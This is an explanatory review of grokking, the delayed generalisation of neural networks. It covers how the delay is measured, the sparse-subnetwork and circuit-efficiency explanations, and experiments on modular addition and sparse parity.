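# Grokking: why neural networks generalise long after fitting their training data, and whether the delay can be predicted

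## What happens in grokking, and how the delay is measured

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the known answers to a set of examples. Researchers keep some examples out of training and use them to check whether the network has learned the underlying rule. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the training examples, and test accuracy, which many papers call validation accuracy, is the share on the held-back examples.

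Training and test accuracy usually rise roughly together. In grokking, training accuracy reaches 100%, or close to it, early on, while test accuracy stays low for anywhere from a thousand steps to hundreds of thousands. Test accuracy then rises too, with no new data or change of settings. The period when training accuracy is near-perfect and test accuracy is low is called the plateau. The delay is the number of training steps between reaching a set training accuracy and reaching a set test accuracy.

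Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. But Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks.

### The original finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small two-layer transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the input symbols. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of all possible questions in division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to do the same, with very little sign of generalisation before step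 100,000.

For that run, the team switched off weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

The long delays appeared near the smallest training set from which the network could generalise in the time allowed. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to 99% training accuracy hardly changed, and if anything fell. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tracked each other closely, with little delay. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

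### Modular addition and sparse parity

Later work has mostly used two tasks. One is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, which is 13 past 97, so the answer is 13. Each number runs from 0 to 96, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used 1,882 of those pairs for training and the other 7,527 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 13 comes after 12. Random guessing is right about 1% of the time.

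Test accuracy on addition can be above chance before grokking because 60 + 50 and 50 + 60 have the same answer. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that it was about the level one gets by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in the training set. On division, where the order matters, it was near zero. The symmetry of addition probably explains why test accuracy on the plateau was 19.9% in Manir and Rupa's example run, which they describe as near chance, although chance is 1%. Their network first adds its internal representations of the two numbers, so both orders give the same output, and with a fifth of the table in training, about a fifth of the test pairs appear there in the opposite order. Low test accuracy on the plateau need not mean that nothing has generalised. One way to avoid the problem is to count both orders as a single question,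 which leaves p(p + 1)/2 questions, or 4,753 for p = 97, as Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*.

In sparse parity, the input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. Suppose the bits that count are the 2nd, 5th and 9th in a string of 40, and their values are −1, +1 and −1. The answer is then +1. Flipping any one of these three changes the answer to −1, while flipping any of the other 37 leaves it the same. The network has to learn from examples which of the 9,880 possible triples is the right one. Finding two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third still determines the sign. Merrill and colleagues gave their network 1,000 random strings of this kind. Chance accuracy is 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

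Training on sparse parity does not always produce a delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the task 15 times under their own settings and saw no delay in any run.

### What a training step does

For each question in modular addition the network produces 97 raw scores, one per possible answer. These are the logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

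probability of answer c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_96)),

where z_c is the logit of answer c. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 97, about 4.6. As the probability on the correct answer nears 1 the loss nears zero, but with finite logits it never quite gets there, so making the correct logit still larger always lowers the loss a little more. (Merrill and colleagues used a different formula for parity, the hinge loss, which does reach exactly zero.)

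For each weight, gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then subtracts the gradient times a small number, called the learning rate, from the weight. One update of all the weights is a step. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a step and an epoch are the same when every step uses the whole training set.

Adaptive optimisers adjust the size of the move for each weight separately. Adam, the usual one, keeps a running average m of a weight's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves the weight by

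learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by the typical size of past gradients, a weight whose gradients are all small can move about as far as one whose gradients are all large.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × decay strength) at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, both common in this literature, each step removes 0.1% of every weight, and a weight with no gradient acting on it would halve in about 690 steps. AdamW is Adam with this rule added. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which proposed AdamW, wrote the factor as (1 − decay strength), without the learning rate. Under that formula, with a strength of 1, the decay would set every weight to zero at each step. PyTorch scales the decay by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central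 Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains, and Truong and colleagues do the same.

An older way to keep weights small is to add a penalty on their squares to the loss. After a rescaling, this is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by √v, so weights with large past gradients shrink less than the rest. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5.

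### Why accuracy can jump when the loss does not

Accuracy counts an answer as right only if the correct logit is the largest. In an example from Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but one wrong answer stays slightly more probable each time. Accuracy would still be zero, although the test loss would have dropped from 4.6 to 0.8. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly even when the network is changing slowly and steadily. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, argue that this happens in modular addition, where the network gradually strengthens a mechanism that treats addition as rotation about a circle.

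Test loss can rise during the plateau. In Power and colleagues' division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment, again without weight decay. Their network fitted the training data near step 300, and test accuracy began to improve after step 100,000. The test loss fell at first, then grew, then dropped rapidly to zero. A rising loss with flat accuracy means the network puts less and less probability on the right answers to questions it already gets wrong. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) define the plateau as a phase in which both training and test loss stagnate, which fits the accuracy curves in these runs better than the loss curves.

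### Where the clock starts and stops

On addition modulo 97, delays range from under a thousand steps to a couple of hundred thousand. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer ten times on half the addition table. Nine of the ten runs fitted the training data by step 800, and the average run generalised at step 1,840. Notsawo and colleagues also used half the table, but with a learning rate ten times lower, and show a run that fitted before step 300 and generalised near step 7,000. Manir and Rupa's example run, which used a fifth of the table and a non-adaptive optimiser, fitted at step 1,000 and generalised at step 33,000. Most of this spread must come from the training settings, but the papers also define the delay differently.

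Notsawo and colleagues use the strictest thresholds, counting from the first step with 100% training accuracy to the first with 100% test accuracy. Manir and Rupa use 99% for both. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measure in epochs, from 99% training accuracy to 98% test accuracy. They chose the lower test threshold because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs before matching the training accuracy, and they did not want to count that slow finish as grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, stop measuring at 90% test accuracy. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) uses no fixed threshold. It counts from when a run comes within 5% of its own best training accuracy to when it comes within 5% of its best test accuracy.

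The choice of threshold can decide whether a run counts as having generalised. Manir and Rupa's example run crossed 99% test accuracy at step 33,000, then levelled off and had reached only 99.35% by step 400,000. By the 100% rule, it had still not generalised when training ended, because it got about 50 of the 7,527 test pairs wrong.

Trends across many runs seem to depend less on the choice of threshold. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the time to generalise is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the training fraction, whichever threshold is used. The fitted exponent is −2.15 at 85% test accuracy and −1.88 at 99%, so doubling the data cuts the time by a factor of 4.4 or 3.7 respectively. The choice of starting point matters even less. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), two markers for the end of fitting, 99% training accuracy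 and a training loss below 0.01, differ by a median of 80 steps.

Some runs reach the test-accuracy threshold and then fall back below it. At high learning rates, accuracy can keep swinging above and below the threshold, so *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) uses the first crossing of 95% as its main measure and reports later drops below it separately. It checks accuracy only every 200 epochs, so it can miss drops shorter than that.

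Runs that never generalise are a bigger problem for averages. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network from five random starting points. Four runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000. They report a mean of 72,000 steps and state that it excludes the fifth run. Including that run at 398,000 steps, its minimum possible delay, nearly doubles the mean to 137,000. The median of all five is 32,000 however long the fifth delay would have been.

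Zhao defines the delay as the ratio of the two times rather than their difference. This ratio is about 1,000 for Power and colleagues' division run and a little over 2 for the ten short runs on half the addition table. It is unclear whether both should be called grokking.

### Why the plateau is puzzling

On the plateau, the network already gets the training examples right, and its training loss is close to zero. However, those examples alone do not determine the rule. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5. A lookup table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 has zero training error, as does the rule, but the table has no answer for 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1. An engineer who watched only the accuracy curves would see a network that had memorised its data and would have good reason to stop the run.

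The weights keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. The gradient is small but not zero, Adam can turn small gradients into sizeable updates, and weight decay, if used, shrinks the weights however low the loss is. Researchers disagree about which of these changes causes generalisation and why it takes so long. Accuracy curves alone will not settle the question. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as distinct events that can happen at different times, for reasons that can differ between runs with similar curves.

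Merrill and colleagues propose that a sparse subnetwork of a few neurons grows and takes over from a dense one that had been producing the outputs. According to the circuit-efficiency account, weight decay favours a generalising mechanism over memorisation because the mechanism needs smaller weights to produce equally large logits. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the weight norm, which starts too large and has to shrink to a range where solutions generalise. In a related view, the network first fits the data with features close to its random starting ones and only slowly forms features suited to the task. Thilak and colleagues point to bouts of optimiser instability late in training, which coincide with jumps in test accuracy. According to Song and Ye, whether there is a delay at all depends on whether a network of a given size memorises the data faster than it learns the rule.

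## The sparse subnetwork that takes over from a dense one

Merrill and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity and found that test accuracy jumped when a handful of neurons began to determine the output. During the plateau before the jump, the answers depended on a large share of the network's 1,000 hidden neurons. By the end of training, six or eight neurons alone gave the same answers as the whole network. They describe grokking as a competition between two subnetworks (subsets of the network's neurons considered on their own), one dense and one sparse.

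### How pruning finds the neurons that matter

The network has one layer of 1,000 neurons between the 40 input bits and a single output. Each neuron multiplies each bit by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule known as ReLU). The output is a weighted sum of the values the neurons pass on, and its sign is the network's answer.

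The team trained the networks with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × f), where f is the output and y is the right answer, +1 or −1. An example adds no loss or gradient once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. They used plain gradient descent in batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. They trained five networks, each with different starting weights and a different set of 1,000 training strings, and tested all five on the same 100 strings.

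To find which neurons mattered at a given step, Merrill and colleagues ranked all 1,000 by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them one by one, starting with the smallest. The active subnetwork is the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that still gives the same answer as the full network on every input in a chosen set. They call the number of neurons in it the effective sparsity, so, confusingly, a low value means a sparse network. The calculation compares the subnetwork only with the full network, and it can be done on the training inputs alone.

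Effective sparsity can overstate how many neurons a network needs, because a neuron's size is only a rough guide to its importance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that had learned addition modulo 31. The networks in one group had 2,048 neurons of nearly equal size in the pruned layer. When the team deleted the smallest neurons first, they had to keep 1,692 on average to hold test accuracy at 95%. When they repeatedly deleted whichever neuron's removal raised the training loss least, 171 were enough. A high effective sparsity on the plateau may therefore be partly due to the neurons' similar sizes, not just to how many the network needs.

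### A few neurons grow and the rest fade

In the parity networks, effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude at the same time as the test loss dropped. Merrill and colleagues traced the neurons of the final sparse subnetwork back through training and compared their average norm with that of all the other neurons and that of a random group of the same size. The three averages stayed close until slightly before the test loss dropped. Then the neurons of the future subnetwork grew rapidly, while the rest slowly shrank. This growth makes the network sparse because the output is a sum, and a few very large terms determine its sign.

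The neurons that ended up in the sparse subnetwork were nearly inactive when training accuracy first passed 98%. The neurons that dominated at that point grew a little more before the jump and then died out. Most of the 1,000 neurons ended with norms close to zero. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay, and also on a harder version of the task where the answer depends on four bits instead of three.

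Merrill and colleagues also checked how often each subnetwork, running alone, agreed with the full network on the test strings. The sparse subnetwork began to reproduce the full network's answers at the jump, and the agreement of the remaining neurons fell afterwards. They take that fall as support for competition between the two subnetworks, but it would have happened even if the remaining neurons had not changed since the plateau, because the full network had just changed its answers. The shrinking norms are better evidence that the dense subnetwork faded.

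### Parity with six neurons

The five final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight has a simple explanation. Three bits can take eight patterns, and a network can give each pattern its own neuron, with a positive outgoing weight if the product of the bits is +1 and a negative one if it is −1. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do it with six. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three bits that count:

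- h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9)
- h₅ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2)
- h₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2)

output = 10 × (h₂ + h₃ + h₅ + h₆) − h₁ − h₄

If the bits are −1, +1 and −1, their product is +1. The total inside h₅ is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the other five totals are negative, so only h₅ passes anything on. The output is 10, and the answer is +1. Flipping the third bit gives −1, +1 and +1. The total inside h₁ is then 1 − 1 + 10 − 9 = 1, the other totals are negative, and the output is −1.

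The saving comes from h₁ and h₄, which together respond to all four patterns whose product is −1. Each also responds to one pattern whose product is +1. For −1, −1 and +1, for example, h₁ is 3, which lowers the output, but h₂ is 1, which adds 10, so the output is 7 and still has the right sign.

Four neurons are enough if the network computes with X, the sum of the three bits. The output 1 + 2 × ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1) is −1 when X is −3 or 1, and +1 when X is −1 or 3, which is correct in all four cases. The leading 1 comes from a neuron that ignores the input. None of the five runs ended with a subnetwork this small. Merrill and colleagues speculate that training finds a variant of the six- or eight-neuron design, but they infer this from the number of neurons left in each run. Checking the surviving weights against the two designs would be a stronger test.

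### The dense network is not only a lookup table

"Memorising" only loosely describes what a network does on the plateau. Before it grokked modular addition, Merrill and colleagues' transformer got swapped pairs right, such as b + a when it had trained on a + b. The same kind of network also fitted the division table, where order matters, so it could tell the two orders apart. The addition network had apparently learned to ignore order, which is part of the rule.

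This result comes from a different network and task than the pruning experiments. On the parity task, test accuracy during the plateau was near chance, so there is no sign that the dense subnetwork had learned anything that generalised to new strings.

### Rivalry or disuse

If the two subnetworks compete in a strong sense, the dense one holds the sparse one back. The hinge loss could cause this, because both subnetworks contribute to the same output, and an example produces no gradient once that output is correct by a margin of at least 1. While the dense neurons supply that margin, the sparse neurons get little or no gradient to make them grow.

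Alternatively, the dense neurons may fade because the network no longer needs them. In this case, the sparse subnetwork grows at its own pace, and once it fits the data, the gradient from the loss is too weak to stop weight decay from shrinking the dense neurons. Their decline is then a result of the takeover and does not explain the delay before it.

Merrill and colleagues' curves fit both accounts, since both predict that a few neurons grow while the rest shrink. To test which is right, one could train a network once to learn which neurons end up in the sparse subnetwork, then repeat the run with the same starting weights and order of examples. In the repeat, one would turn off weight decay for all the other neurons from the middle of the plateau, so that they stayed large. If these other neurons hold the sparse subnetwork back, it should now grow later or not at all. If they only fade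 from disuse, the sparse neurons should grow when they did in the first run, and their output, measured separately, should become correct at about the same step as before.

Deleting the dense neurons during the plateau would be a cruder test, because it would also destroy the fit to the training data and so produce large new gradients. Another option is to retrain a sparse subnetwork from the start. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites an experiment in which such subnetworks, called "grokking tickets", generalised faster than dense networks of the same norm.

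Sager and colleagues ran an intervention that bears on part of the question. Their networks for addition modulo 31 also became sparser during the delay. As a measure they used

(sum of the neurons' outgoing norms)² / (number of neurons × sum of the squared norms),

which is 1 when all neurons have equal outgoing weights and close to zero when a few have nearly all the weight. In a layer of 256 neurons it was 0.997 when the network first fitted the training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it hardly changed after that.

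They then rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. The networks still grokked, but the layer had the equivalent of 254 equally weighted neurons instead of 154, and mean test accuracy was 97.6% instead of 99.8%. On this task, grokking does not require a few neurons to take over. A generalising mechanism may still have replaced a memorising one, but if so, it did so largely within the same neurons.

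The same paper shows that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the pull of weight decay. Adjusting only each neuron's decay raised the measure to 0.993, as high as with equal gradients. Equalising the gradients but keeping each neuron's old ratio of gradient to decay left it at 0.574. These results support the idea that neurons disappear through disuse.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion by separating the effects of the loss and weight decay on each neuron's growth. They trained on modular addition with a tenth of the training labels randomised. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the weights of the few that grew followed a regular wave. In their approximation for small weights, a neuron's growth depends only on its own weights, so neurons do not compete, and each neuron's starting values and the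 strength of decay determine whether it survives. The approximation applies only to the start of training. Later, when the outputs are large, each neuron changes the gradients of the others.

These experiments explain why unneeded neurons vanish. They leave open whether the dense neurons slow the others down while they are still there.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Once a network has learned the rule, it no longer needs memorised answers for correctly labelled examples, but it can fit wrong labels only by memorising them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, after giving random labels to 35% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network both memorised and generalised, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong labels, and on the test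 set.

Doshi and colleagues could tell the two kinds of neuron apart by their weights. A hidden neuron has one incoming weight for each value of the first number, from 0 to 96. In neurons that implement the rule, these weights rise and fall like a wave as the number increases. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies. The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of the waves' strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It is high when one frequency dominates and low when many are equally strong. They averaged this ratio over each neuron's three lists of weights (one for each input number and one for the answers). Across the 500 neurons, the values fell into two groups.

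Deleting neurons starting with the least wave-like lowered accuracy on the mislabelled training pairs, but left it high on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs. Overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of correct labels. When deletion started with the most wave-like neurons, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. This is stronger evidence for two subnetworks than the parity experiment provides, because each order of deletion removes one ability and spares the other.

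With enough weight decay, the networks ended up giving the true sum even for training pairs with wrong labels. They first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets, and only later stopped reproducing the wrong labels. So on this task, the networks learned the rule while the memorising neurons were still present. The later stage also shows that weight decay can remove neurons that are still in use. The memorising neurons were still lowering the training loss, but removing them reduced the weight penalty by more than it raised that loss. The circuit-efficiency account builds on this kind of trade-off.

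The fate of those neurons is less certain. Doshi and colleagues argue that weight decay converts memorising neurons into generalising ones, because networks trained with stronger decay contain fewer memorising neurons and more generalising ones. However, this comparison doesn't track individual neurons through the change. In Merrill and colleagues' parity networks, the curves for individual neurons show that most of them faded to almost nothing. If conversion is common on addition, "takeover" is the wrong description there, because the same neurons switch from memorising to generalising.

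Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a less tidy division. They trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the network's test accuracy suggested that it had failed to learn addition. Liu and Lu then filtered the weights, keeping only the strongest frequency of each neuron's outgoing weights and the matching frequency of its incoming ones. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, while the discarded parts, run as a separate network, kept most of the ability to reproduce the wrong labels.

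The filter alone could not have produced the rule. For a neuron's waves to add two numbers, the offset for the first number plus the offset for the second must equal the offset for the answer. The filter doesn't change the offsets learned in training, and in the trained networks they closely matched this equation.

Deleting whole neurons improved test accuracy far less than the filter did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons in two ways, one of which was the ratio that Doshi and colleagues used, and the result held for both. Filtering after deleting neurons also did worse than filtering the full network. The neurons that carried the rule were therefore also storing wrong labels, which means that the memorising and generalising circuits (the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs) shared neurons in these networks.

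The two studies differ in several settings that could explain the contrast. Doshi and colleagues used neurons that square their input, a squared-error loss and 35% wrong labels in their pruning test. Liu and Lu used ReLU and the softmax loss, and their pruning helped more when fewer labels were wrong. Their filter depends on knowing in advance that the solution to modular addition consists of waves. If a task's solution is unknown, only the weaker method, deleting neurons, would be available.

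### Does sparse parity show a delay at all?

Merrill and colleagues' account rests on a task where later studies disagree about whether grokking happens.

| Study | Length of string | Training examples | Optimiser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | 40 bits | 1,000 | Plain gradient descent, batches of 32 | Delay |
| Truong and colleagues, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* | 20, 30 or 40 bits | Described as abundant | AdamW | No delay in 15 runs |
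| Sager and colleagues | 20 bits | About 2,000 or about 300 | Adam, whole training set per step | No delay |
| Truong and colleagues, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* | Not stated | Not stated | AdamW, whole training set per step | "Grokking occurs" |

In each of the first three studies, the label depends on three bits. The last two papers by Truong and colleagues come from overlapping teams, and part of their disagreement may be over terminology. For parity, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* discusses how the time to 90% test accuracy changes with the learning rate, but does not compare it with the time the network took to fit its training data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* also counts parity runs as having grokked because they passed 95% test accuracy, but says they did so without a delay. With 40 bits, its networks generalised an average of 120 steps before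 they had fitted the training set. The later paper's runs may have had a real delay under other settings, but its text does not establish one.

The remaining question is why Merrill and colleagues saw a delay when the other two studies did not. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* attributes its result to plentiful data and to a network that finds the parity rule directly, without first building a lookup table. Data size is unlikely to be the whole answer, because Sager and colleagues' smaller training set had only about 300 examples, fewer than Merrill and colleagues used, even relative to string length. Sager and colleagues' shorter string makes the search easier, with 1,140 possible triples instead of 9,880, but Truong and colleagues also saw no delay with 40 bits.

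Weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step in both studies, although its nominal strength differs. Merrill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 with a decay of 0.01, while Truong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 with a decay of 1.

The optimiser and the loss are the more likely causes. Both studies without a delay used a form of Adam, which can turn small gradients into sizeable updates. Sager and colleagues also used the softmax loss, whose gradients never quite vanish. Merrill and colleagues combined plain gradient descent with the hinge loss, whose gradients do vanish. That combination could plausibly leave a network stuck with its first solution until weight decay has shrunk the weights behind it. None of these papers tests this idea by changing the optimiser or the loss alone. Rerunning Merrill and colleagues' set-up with AdamW, and then separately with the softmax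 loss, would test it.

Sager and colleagues' parity runs also show that a network can become sparse without any delay. Their measure of how evenly the weights are spread ended at 0.15 on the larger training set, so a small share of the neurons held most of the weight. When the gradients were made equal, it ended at 0.96, and test accuracy was 100% either way. On modular addition, the same change had left the networks with a delay and almost no sparsity, so grokking can also happen without a sparse subnetwork.

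## Weight decay favours the circuit that needs less weight

A generalising circuit doesn't need to be sparse or have its own neurons to replace a memorising one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of circuit by how much weight each needs. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm.

Their explanation of grokking requires three conditions. The task must allow both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that give the right answers on the training data. The generalising circuit must be more efficient. Training must also strengthen it more slowly, so that the network memorises first. Weight decay then moves the network from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

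### How one circuit displaces the other

In their analysis, training reduces

total loss = softmax loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²,

where α is the strength of weight decay. Larger logits keep lowering the softmax loss after a network has fitted its training data, but they need larger weights, which raise the second term. The memorising circuit therefore grows until a slightly larger logit would cost as much in weight norm as it saves in softmax loss.

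At that balance, the softmax loss still has a gradient, but weight decay cancels its effect on the memorising circuit. The generalising circuit can raise the correct logits with less weight, so the same gradient outweighs weight decay there and the circuit grows. As the correct logits get larger, the gradient weakens until it no longer offsets weight decay on the memorising circuit, which shrinks. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

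The formula only approximates the team's experiments, which used AdamW instead of a penalty in the loss.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated a task with 113 possible answers, in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table. The generalising table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer on every question. The memorising table does the same on training questions, but on each test question it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The logit of answer y is

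o(y) = w_G × o_G(y) + w_M × o_M(y),

where o_G and o_M are the entries in the two tables. Training changes only the multipliers w_G and w_M.

Each multiplier is the product of two "subweights", w_G = g₁ × g₂ and w_M = m₁ × m₂. Both g₁ and m₁ start at zero, so neither table contributes at first. The speed of learning depends on m₂, which starts at 1, and g₂, which starts at 0.005. The gradient on g₁ is proportional to g₂, and a change in g₁ moves w_G only in proportion to g₂. The generalising multiplier therefore grows 40,000 (1/0.005²) times more slowly than the memorising one at first. Its growth speeds up later because each subweight increases the gradient on the other.

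The last part of the model is the weight decay penalty, which depends on each circuit's weight norm. A circuit with multiplier w has a norm of w^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm when the multiplier is 1. The team set P to 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. They took the exponent from simple ReLU networks, where doubling every weight in a network with κ layers and no biases multiplies the output by 2^κ. They set κ to 1.2, which makes the squared norm w^(5/3) × P².

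Suppose the two multipliers have to add up to 9, so that the correct logit on every training question is 9. The softmax loss is then about 0.014 however the total is divided, but the squared norm varies widely:

| Memorising multiplier | Generalising multiplier | Total squared norm | Answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 155.8 | Wrong |
| 8 | 1 | 129.0 | Wrong |
| 5 | 4 | 68.6 | Wrong |
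| 1 | 8 | 36.0 | Right |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 | Right |

Moving one unit of logit to the generalising circuit cuts the penalty by 17%. By the third row, the penalty has fallen by more than half, but the wrong answer still has the larger logit on every test question. Test accuracy jumps only when the generalising multiplier exceeds the memorising one.

The total squared norm is smallest when the efficient circuit produces 8 units of the logit and the less efficient one produces 1. When κ is below 2, a circuit's squared norm rises faster than its logit, so a small contribution from the less efficient circuit adds less squared norm than the last unit from the efficient one. Varma and colleagues prove that the best multipliers are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which is 1/P³ here. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit should produce the whole logit.

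With all three ingredients in place, the generalising multiplier began to grow significantly only around step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising one, and the total norm fell. When the team made the generalising circuit less efficient by raising its P to 4, the test loss stayed high throughout. By their formula, that circuit would get only a ninth of the total even at the optimum, too little to change a test answer. When they instead gave both circuits the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss, without a delay. They did not simulate a task that has no generalising circuit to switch to.

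The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient to produce grokking. But the team set by hand how much weight each circuit needs and how fast it is learned, so the simulation can't show that a real network's generalising circuit needs less weight or takes longer to learn than its memorising circuit.

### Why memorising gets more expensive with more data

Varma and colleagues argue that a circuit's efficiency depends on the number of training examples. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer on each new example, so its weights can stay as they are. A memorising circuit almost always gets a new example wrong, so it needs extra weight to fit that example while still fitting the old ones. As the training set grows, it needs a larger and larger norm to produce the same logits.

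With only a handful of examples, memorising should need less weight than generalising, because storing three or four sums takes less than building a mechanism that computes every sum. The two must then need equal weight at some dataset size, called the critical dataset size, provided the task has enough possible examples to reach it.

Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the generalising circuit has a squared norm of 1,500 and memorising adds 1 to the squared norm per example. The critical dataset size is then 1,500, where the two norms are equal. With 3,000 examples, memorising requires twice the squared norm of generalising, so weight decay favours the generalising circuit. With 750, it requires half as much, so weight decay doesn't push the network to stop memorising.

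The strength of weight decay should not move this point. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so penalties that were equal stay equal. In the simulation, the 8 to 1 division is the same for any α above zero. Stronger decay may change how soon a network switches, but not which circuit has the smaller penalty. This argument assumes that the ratio between the two penalties is the same for small logits as for large ones, because stronger decay also shrinks the logits. That holds in the simulation, where both circuits have the same κ, but it might not hold in real networks.

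The same reasoning applies to tasks other than arithmetic. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses it for transformers that learn single facts and conclusions drawn by combining them. Each extra conclusion in the training set is one more thing to memorise, but a circuit that derives conclusions from facts needs no extra weight to handle it. At the paper's ratio of 18 conclusions per fact, models can reach high accuracy on unseen conclusions before they finish fitting the training set.

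### Measuring the cost of a logit

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from the theory and tested them on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. They used a one-layer transformer, trained with AdamW on the whole training set at each step.

The first prediction was that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalising does not. Testing this required networks with only one kind of circuit. For pure memorisation, the team trained on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For pure generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which more than 95% of the logits' overall size came from waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for a few whole numbers k. The known generalising circuit for modular addition builds its logits from these waves, each of which peaks when c is the right answer.

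They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and compared networks with similar logits. As predicted, the weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size for networks trained on random labels, but stayed flat for those that generalised.

The measurements also varied a lot from seed to seed. Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits can implement the same rule with different amounts of weight, for instance by using different values of k, and that the starting weights determine which one the network learns. If so, each run has its own critical dataset size.

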